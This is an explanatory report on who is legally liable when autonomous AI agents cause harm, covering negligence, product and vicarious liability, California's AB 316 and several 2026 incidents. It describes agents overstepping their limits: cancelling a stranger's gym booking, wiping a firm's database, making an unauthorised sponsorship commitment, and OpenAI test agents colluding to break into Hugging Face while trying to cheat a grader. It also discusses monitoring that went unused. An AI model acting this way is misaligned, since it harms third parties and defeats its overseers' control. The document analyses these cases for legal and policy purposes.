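# Liability for autonomous AI actions: legal enforcement, public perception and wealthy defendants

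## What is the difference between being liable and being held to account?

Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or undergo punishment for a harm. Accountability is what the responsible party actually bears, whether a payment, a punishment, lost business or a forced change of conduct. One often occurs without the other. For example, a company can be liable but never pay, or lose customers over a harm for which no court would have made it pay. Liability for autonomous AI actions is the area of law that deals with harm an AI agent does when no person chose that harm. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little or no human direction at each step. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use. They may be the same company.

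A small case from Australia shows the difference. In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that the gym's booking software let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the stranger at the head of a waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the software did check permissions before letting one user add another to a list, and nobody appears to have told the stranger.

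Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that four parties could be liable for the agent's action, namely the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system. Liability depends largely on what Andrew authorised and which risks anyone could reasonably have foreseen. Published accounts disagree on the order of events, which would matter to Andrew's defence. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), says Andrew wanted the result but had not explicitly approved the step that produced it.

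It is much easier to say who was left worse off. The stranger lost a place in the queue, and there is no sign that anyone else lost anything.

The same thing can happen with more money at stake. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, also running on a Claude model, wiped the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups the firm could reach. When customers arrived for their cars, rental companies could not find their records. The founder, Jer Crane, contacted lawyers, and the cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data. By then PocketOS and its customers had suffered the disruption, whoever was legally at fault.

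An AI agent cannot itself bear legal responsibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. AI systems are objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, so nobody can sue an agent, and an agent owns no assets for a court to seize. When an object does harm, courts trace the harm to a subject, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of a dog, or else treat it as an act of God for which nobody is responsible. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid liability by telling a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it, according to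 Consumer NZ.

### Three kinds of proceeding

If the agent cannot answer for its actions, somebody has to bring a case against a person or company that can. The three ways to do this differ in who starts the case, what that party must prove and what the outcome is.

The injured person or business starts a **private lawsuit**. In the United States and England, the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not. The usual remedy is damages, which is money to make up for the loss, but a court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Most such claims over AI will probably rest on negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) sets out the test in English law, under which the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty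 of care, breached it and so caused the loss.

Under strict liability, claimants do not have to prove carelessness, which makes their job far easier. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will apply it to AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Congress could change the rule. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

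Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for the acts of another. The doctrine requires a wrongdoer that the law recognises, and an AI agent is not one, even if it does an employee's work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that explains how English law is likely to treat new technology, concluded in July 2026 that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that an employer may still be liable for staff who use one. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court.

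**Regulators and attorneys general** bring the second kind of proceeding, on behalf of the public. They must usually prove, to the same civil standard as a private claimant, that a company broke a statute or endangered people at large. They can seek remedies that few private claimants get. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists most of its demands in its title; abatement is an order to remove a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices, a remedy called disgorgement. Civil penalties generally go to the government, so a state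 can win such a case without the victim receiving anything.

In the United States, only public prosecutors can bring a **criminal prosecution**. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for most crimes includes proving criminal intent, a state of mind such as purpose or knowledge. They can obtain sanctions that nobody else can, including prison for individuals. A court can fine a company but cannot imprison it. Intent is the obvious obstacle when software acted unprompted, and Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires it. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable.

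*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs announced or filed complaints against OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. Many of the states' claims resembled ones that Meta had settled in August and had little to do with rogue agents. The complaints show that there are plenty of claimants, but not whether their cases will succeed.

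### From harm to accountability

A company is fully accountable only after a case has passed through seven steps, and the case can fail at any of them. Somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company, pursues the company and proves the case. A court or agency then imposes a sanction, and the company pays it and changes its conduct.

Someone has to notice what an AI agent did before anyone can be held to account for it. The stranger at the gym may still not know why the booking vanished. Companies can miss what happened too. In its complaint, California points out that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face, days later. OpenAI held the records of what its agents were doing, yet Hugging Face, the victim, had to raise the alarm. A victim with weaker security staff might not have noticed the attack.

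Tracing who did what is harder for agents than for most products. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to one agent, which splits the work among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct who or what did each part. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports this worry and a related one about open-source models, which thousands of developers copy and modify without any one organisation maintaining every version. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried and told Axios that a court need not look inside the system, because the circumstances alone may be enough to infer fault, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

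Lior is surely right about the car, but a car that runs a red light is one object with a short list of possible defendants. The inference shows that something went wrong, but it is less help to a court choosing among a model developer, an agent designer, a cloud provider and a user. Responsibility is easy to trace when one company presents the output to the public under its own name. In June 2026, for example, a German court had little trouble holding Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it treated as an expression of Google's own business (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

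Someone must also think the case is worth bringing. Few people would hire a lawyer over a place in a gym class, and a harm spread over a million people may go unpursued because each person loses too little to sue. Class actions and attorneys general exist partly to address such harms. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is in gridlock.

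Proving liability depends on evidence that the defendant usually holds. By mid-August 2026, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California now accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has decided who is right, but a dispute like this can slow a case down before anyone argues about fault.

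Even winning a claim does not guarantee that the defendant is held to account. Damages are based on the claimant's loss, so a claimant in PocketOS's position, whose data came back, has less to recover than the drama of the event would suggest. The party that loses in court may also not be the one that finally pays, because businesses use contracts to shift losses along the supply chain. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that such terms will remain the main way commercial parties allocate AI risk between themselves. A developer with a strong bargaining position may have made its customers responsible for the loss years before the harm occurred.

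Only the last step, changed conduct, protects the next person. A company can pay in full and still not change its conduct if paying costs less.

A legal system can look fairly reliable at each stage and still fail to hold anyone to account for most harms. If four in five cases got through each of the seven steps, only about 21% would reach the end (0.8⁷). Even if nine in ten got through each step, fewer than half would reach the end. These rates are made up, and the steps are not independent, since a company that is easy to trace is also easier to pursue.

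In reply to a lawsuit that no court has yet decided, OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports since the Hugging Face incident. If that account is accurate, the company changed its conduct without a judgment. Bad publicity and the threat of enforcement arrived at about the same time, with the attorneys general already asking for documents within weeks of the incident, so it is hard to tell whether public opinion caused the change.

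### What "public perception" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that people use "public perception" for at least three different things.

One way of being held to account is **blame**, which depends on whom ordinary people think responsible. Commentators on the gym story split. The security researcher Florian Roth blamed Andrew, who had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. A TechRadar writer thought the gym's system should never have been so easy to break, and an Engadget writer wondered whether users were now supposed to ask for a class "without any hacking". These pundits' views are weak evidence of how the wider public divides blame. The public's judgments can matter directly in court, though, because American juries consist of ordinary people.

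**Reputation** is a company's standing with those it deals with: customers, investors, staff and partners. It can survive public anger if the angry people were never going to be customers. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *AI Liability Risks Mute Impact of Trump's State-Law Targeting* (2025) expected companies to keep to stricter AI standards to secure customers' trust, even if the federal government attacked the state laws that required them. This is a forecast, and trust may not be the only motive, since the same article notes that large companies already have to follow international AI rules.

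**Political pressure** works on officials. Most US state attorneys general are elected, so they have reason to notice what angers the public. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This kind of pressure ends in enforcement or new law, so it isn't simply an alternative to the courts.

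### Three possible answers

One view is that legal enforcement decides whether a company answers for what its agents do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". The reasoning is that a company that expects to pay for harm will spend money on preventing it. If this is right, companies should change their conduct where their legal exposure is greatest and take less care where the law has gaps. Some critics accept this logic but doubt that the courts are ready. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that heavy reliance on private lawsuits may be premature while norms around AI are still forming and judges lack technical expertise. LawAI, a research institute that favours liability as a tool, concedes that existing law may penalise the wrong parties and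 leave some victims with nothing.

A rival view is that **public perception** determines whether a company is held to account. Companies would then respond to blame, lost trust and angry officials well before a court ruled, and two equally strong legal cases would end differently if only one made the news. Evidence for this view has to separate the effect of lost trust from that of expected legal costs, since a fall in share price may reflect either.

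The bleakest possibility is that neither being liable nor being held to account has much effect on a rich defendant. A company with billions of dollars can pay a penalty out of revenue, outlast a claimant in court and keep customers who have no better alternative. Evidence against this would be a wealthy company giving up something it valued, such as a profitable product or a planned release, because of a case or a scandal. A large settlement would not be enough, because a sum that would ruin PocketOS might be a minor expense for a company the size of Google.

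## Which legal rules apply when no person chose the harmful act?

No country has a complete set of liability rules for AI agents, and in 2026 Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on the subject. Lawyers have to work with older rules about careless people, faulty goods and employees who misbehave. How much those rules help a victim depends heavily on the details, so this section applies them all to one invented case.

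Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to buy its stock. A manager tells the agent to get an order for 400 chairs accepted by midnight. The supplier's ordering system rejects the order because another customer has reserved the chairs. The agent discovers that the retailer's login also gives it control of the supplier's database. It wipes the database, which removes the reservation, and places the order again. Nobody at the retailer asked for this or knew about it. The supplier loses a week of sales and pays a contractor to rebuild its records.

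The supplier should first check its contract with the retailer, but ordinary trading terms may not mention deleted data, and the supplier has no contract with the company that developed the agent. If no contract covers the loss, the supplier needs a legal rule that doesn't depend on one.

### Negligence

Negligence is the obvious claim. An agent cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the usual test of duty, breach and causation applies to the retailer. The claim must therefore concern something that people at the retailer did or failed to do. They may have let the agent delete records without asking anyone, or left it unwatched that evening.

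The supplier's claim may fail for a reason unrelated to AI. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. Such a claim generally needs a "special relationship" between the parties, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's note on a draft of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement. It is arguable whether a wiped database counts as damaged property. The supplier's dealings with the retailer might be close enough to create a special relationship, but it has had no dealings with the developer.

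Causation is harder to prove than it would be with a human buyer. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If the retailer should have made a manager approve every deletion, the supplier has to show that this would have stopped the wipe, but an agent that got round one obstacle might have got round that one too. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that the taskforce sees no particular difficulty with causation in general, because English courts can relax the test and ask whether the carelessness "materially contributed" to the damage.

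The best evidence would be the agent's log of its actions, in order. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) wants courts to treat such logs as the main evidence of where an agent departed from the task its user authorised.

As a partial defence, the retailer can also argue that the supplier was partly at fault for issuing a login that could delete everything. If a court agrees, it can reduce the damages to match, but according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, this defence never defeats a claim completely in English law.

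A developer's liability depends heavily on what it built. The taskforce thinks the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for the harm the application does. The provider of a general-purpose model mostly won't be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or not properly tested. If the purchasing agent is a specialised tool running on somebody else's model, the supplier has a better claim against the tool's maker. There may be exceptions, since the taskforce also accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists this among the findings that may surprise readers.

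### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the supplier would have to prove only that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The supplier would have difficulty with such a claim almost everywhere, even though not having to prove carelessness would help when it is hard to find.

In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI only when it is part of something tangible, such as a robot. An AI purchasing agent is pure software, so it probably falls outside the Act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

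American courts apply different tests to different kinds of product defect. When a claimant says that a product's design or warnings were defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. They apply strict liability in the full sense to manufacturing defects, where an item leaves the factory different from its design. An AI agent fits neither category well. Two copies of the same agent may behave differently on the same task, and a copy that wipes a database may be working exactly as built. The claimant would probably have to call this a design defect and describe a safer design.

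The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, whether sold alone or inside a machine, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This would help people harmed by an opaque AI agent.

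The directive compensates only human beings, so the furniture supplier cannot claim under it. It covers destroyed data, such as family photographs deleted by the owner's AI agent, but not data used for professional purposes, such as an order book.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability would suit the supplier best, because it applies even to an employer that chose and supervised its staff perfectly. If a human buyer had wiped the database to get the chairs, the retailer would very likely have to pay. Because the rule does not cover software, the supplier would more or less have to prove negligence by finding a person at the retailer who did something wrong, such as whoever connected the agent to a login with too much access.

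English law makes an exception for duties that a defendant cannot delegate. Whittaker gives the example of a hospital trust, which owes such a duty to its patients and cannot escape liability by blaming the outside company that developed a defective AI tool. A retailer is unlikely to owe its supplier a comparable duty.

American lawyers are more willing to reason by analogy. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks general principles of agency law favour holding the company responsible, and that courts will look at the permissions, credentials and instructions it gave the agent. Yao suggests borrowing the distinction between a detour and a "frolic". An employer is liable if a delivery driver crashes while taking a slightly longer route, but not if the driver had gone off on a private errand. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he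 slept, it committed him to paying 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship, which he had not authorised.

The analogy seems to favour the supplier. An agent has no private errands, and this one wiped the database to buy the chairs, so almost everything it does would count as a detour. But this argument may make liability too broad. An employer's liability for a human employee is limited because the employee has a life outside work. Without some other limit, a deployer would be liable for whatever its agent did.

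Contract law already addresses part of this problem. Under a US federal statute from 2000, a contract is not invalid just because software made it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. The retailer could therefore own 400 chairs even if it denies responsibility for how it got them.

### When does a surprising act become foreseeable?

Most of the supplier's difficulties in a negligence claim concern foreseeability. A company is careless only if a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen a risk and done something about it, and even then it pays only for the kinds of loss it could have foreseen. People at the retailer will testify, truthfully, that they never imagined a purchasing agent might wipe a supplier's database.

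Harm from AI is harder to foresee than harm from most machines because developers value AI systems partly for finding solutions that nobody thought of. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that an AI system can reach its objective in unexpected ways, and raises the question of whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted the failure. If liability depended on predicting the exact act, developers would have a stronger defence when their systems were less predictable, and therefore a reason to learn as little as possible about their own products.

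Courts do not require a defendant to have been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The taskforce takes the same approach to AI. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

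Whether an act was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody foresaw that an agent would wipe a chair supplier's reservations to meet a midnight deadline, but many people could have foreseen that an agent might delete data it should have left alone. If the court asked only whether an AI system might do something harmful, it would in effect abolish the foreseeability requirement, because anyone who reads the news could foresee that.

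Anat Lior, a Drexel law professor, favours a fairly general description. According to Yao, she holds that AI systems' failures to do what people intend are foreseeable as a class, even if particular failures are not. Yao accepts that this can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide the blame. The retailer, the toolmaker and the model's developer could all have foreseen that agents sometimes go wrong, so a court still has to decide which of them should have prevented this wipe.

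Foreseeability also changes over time, because companies can learn from each published incident. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The Davos story appeared in March. In April a coding agent wiped the PocketOS database, and by the end of August the gym agent had used access that nobody meant it to have. A retailer that now gives an agent a login that can delete a database would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a deletion, though it would have had a much better defence two years earlier.

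Courts judge a defendant by what a reasonable company would have known at the time, so the first victim of a new kind of failure has the weakest claim. Later victims benefit from the first case, even if the first victim lost it. But this helps little if the failures keep changing. News about deleted databases does not make it foreseeable that an agent will manipulate an auction, and more capable AI systems will be able to do harm in ways that earlier ones could not.

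An accident can be foreseeable even if the retailer was not careless, so the supplier still has to say what the retailer should have done. Baker McKenzie describes official guidance that helps with this, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners urge organisations to give agents the least access they need, keep logs and have humans oversee the agents. A retailer that ignored all this would look careless. If it followed the guidance and its agent wiped the database anyway, the supplier might well have to bear the loss.

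A developer that publishes honest reports of its agents' failures gives future claimants evidence, which might tempt it to publish less. Withholding the reports would be risky, however, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records, and a developer that knew about a danger and hid it is in a far worse position than one that merely should have known.

### What California's AB 316 changes

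In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's *Civil Code* as section 1714.46 and, according to Baker Botts, took effect on January 1, 2026. If the supplier sued in California, the rule would apply to both the retailer and the developer.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports no known case of a defendant winning with this argument and cites Air Canada as a defendant that tried it. Business groups did not defend the argument itself, but TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read the bill as a ban on any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, including evidence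 on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Senate's *AB 316* (2025) records floor amendments on September 2, 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three issues.

So the retailer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did it. It can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury might find the two arguments hard to tell apart. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof".

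The law is probably most useful when several parties share the blame. It lets a defendant offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", but an AI agent is not a legal person. A jury dividing responsibility for the lost database can assign shares to the retailer, the developer and the supplier itself. On the most natural reading, it cannot assign half to the agent and leave no one to pay that half of the damages.

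### Two decided cases

Courts have so far dealt more with AI systems that produced false statements than with agents that took destructive actions. Two of the false-statement cases are still useful because the defendants argued in several ways that they were not responsible for their own software's output.

After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

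The case is famous for the idea that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase the tribunal used to summarise Air Canada's position. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but had not explained why. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also said that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. The airline's third defence relied on its contract terms and failed because it never produced the relevant ones.

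*Moffatt* is weak authority because a small-claims tribunal decided it on written submissions, with no lawyers named on either side and no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Still, its approach to fault comes close to strict liability in practice. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without asking what more the airline could have done or whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake. That approach was easy to take in a case about a wrong answer on a company's own website, but a court may hesitate to follow it in a harder case with larger damages.

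In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a scam got an AI summary that began by confirming their suspicions. It linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps. On May 28, the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making these claims (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The court awarded no damages because the publisher had asked only for an interim injunction.

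Google argued that it was only displaying other websites' content. The court disagreed, because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims found on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results. Google then argued that it should be treated like a search engine, which German courts hold liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges replied that people need search engines to use the internet, but do not need AI summaries. In any case, the publisher had complained on February 2, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text.

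Google's lawyers also said that users know they should check AI output against the links. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful because a reader could disprove it with more research. It added that the feature would be of little use if everybody had to check everything.

Part of the reasoning would apply quite well to agents. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, since none of them had made the false claims. If Google were not responsible either, the publisher would have had no adequate protection against a claim that existed only in the AI summary. The furniture supplier is in a similar position because there is no human hacker for it to sue instead.

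Under German law, the supplier could get an order keeping the retailer's agent away from its systems without proving that anyone was careless. For damages, however, German law generally requires fault, so the parties would again have to argue about foreseeability. The Munich ruling may also not last. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that other German courts have been moving in the same direction under different statutes, and one of those cases, from Hamm, can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

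### Words and actions

Claimants in the United States face two more defences when the harm is caused by words. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* mentions two American defamation suits against Google over AI output, one by the solar company Wolf River Electric and the other by the activist Robby Starbuck, who is seeking $15 million.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim has to sue the user. The developer of a chatbot can try to argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. But a service loses the protection for content it helped to create, even in part, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. The Munich judges made a similar distinction between a company's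 own content and other people's, under different law. American courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes.

The other defence is free speech. A developer may say that its chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, or that users have a right to receive it, so awarding damages would punish expression. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida declined to accept this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a companion chatbot. That was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and other courts may disagree.

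Neither defence fits the wiped database. The supplier is complaining about a deletion, not about anything the retailer published, and nobody else "provided" that deletion. Courts do not treat hacking as protected expression, even though a human hacker, like an agent, acts by sending text to other computers. Baker McKenzie says more generally that agents bring AI under laws written for actions, such as those on computer access, as well as the content rules that apply to chatbots.

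The division does not hold when an agent publishes something, as in the attack on the software maintainer. The person who ran that agent had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not read this one before it appeared. In an American defamation case, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. That is hard to prove against somebody who never saw the statement, so the absence of a human author could help the defendant. In Munich it counted against Google, because the judges gave the company's freedom of expression less weight when an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

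Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that, under English law, a business that uses AI to publish content will most likely be liable as a commercial publisher, and that it will not be able to use several common defences if no human reviewed the text.

### Should liability depend on fault at all?

Some scholars think courts should not have to find a careless human. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The classic example is blasting with explosives, where those responsible pay for the damage however careful they were. Weil objects to negligence because it has courts ask whether a developer failed to take a particular precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably safe, the developer may have taken every known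 precaution, even though the decision that mattered was whether to release the system at all.

For example, suppose that precautions costing $20,000 a year would reduce the annual chance of a $1 million wipe from 3% to 0.5%. The expected annual loss would fall from $30,000 to $5,000. Because that $25,000 saving exceeds the cost of the precautions, a retailer that skips them is careless. If the retailer takes them, it isn't careless, and the supplier bears the remaining expected loss of $5,000 a year.

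Now suppose the agent saves the retailer $23,000 a year before it pays for precautions. Under negligence, the retailer uses the agent and comes out $3,000 ahead, although the two companies together are $2,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the retailer would also have to cover the other $5,000, so it would go back to human buyers. Economists call this the activity-level problem. Negligence makes people take care but does not make them consider whether the activity is worth its remaining risk.

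Strict liability also means that the victim does not have to work out what happened inside someone else's software. *Solicitors Journal* compares AI agents to animals. In common law countries, the keeper of a domesticated animal is usually liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable because keeping it exposes the community to an unpredictable risk. A simple purchasing tool might be like a dog, and an agent with broad powers over other people's systems more like a tiger.

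One argument for keeping negligence is that it already works. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI mostly resembles other products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. Causation has long been hard to prove in medical cases too, because it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have made a difference, and courts have found ways to deal with this. Herbosch also warns that developers may abandon worthwhile AI systems if they must pay for all of the harm but earn only part of the benefit, since some systems benefit many people who do not pay for them.

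Under strict liability, careful companies would still save money because they would have fewer accidents to pay for. This weakens another objection from critics, that the rule would treat careful and careless companies alike. The worry about lost benefits is more serious, though how serious depends on the system. A purchasing agent mostly benefits the retailer that uses it, and it is hard to see why the supplier should subsidise that benefit.

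The two sides' positions overlap. One of Herbosch's refinements is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, the category of defect for which American courts already impose strict liability. As incidents accumulate, negligence will also cover more of the cases that worry Weil. By the end of 2026, the furniture supplier could probably persuade a court that a retailer had been careless to give an agent unsupervised power over another company's database. Strict liability would matter more when the harm was of a new kind or the company had taken every sensible precaution. Even then, it might not help the supplier, because the rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers harm to people and property, and a court may decide that the supplier lost only money.

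## What happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Since then, state attorneys general, an advocacy group, and American and European regulators have tried to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in, or have said they might. By early December, none of them had obtained a judgment, a fine or a court order.

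### The break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that autonomous agents had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had looked for a way to cheat.

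OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It attributed most of the activity to an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents gained nothing from the break-in because they had acted on a mistaken assumption about how OpenAI's grading worked.

News reports usually say that 700 agents took part in the attack, which is roughly right. The figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026); OpenAI's August post does not say how many agents attacked. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and it warns that they miss a small part of the activity.

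The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for two and a half days, but the whole attack lasted longer. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign took about four and a half days.

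Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Dubach points out that this number covers only customers' content, not everything the agents reached. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, so most of its provable loss is probably cleanup costs.

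Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's part in the attack. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. Even by that account, OpenAI noticed the activity three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

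### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's August account is unusually frank, and claimants will use it to their advantage. In late May, an internal team saw an agent get disallowed internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

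OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate would help a negligence claimant prove causation, but it does not settle the question, because an alert prevents harm only if someone responds to it properly. OpenAI's staff had responded to the July 5 problem, yet the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

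Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents involving their own agents. Anthropic reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. More OpenAI incidents also came to light, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a software distribution service, and others on Australian government websites.

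### Fifteen states write a letter

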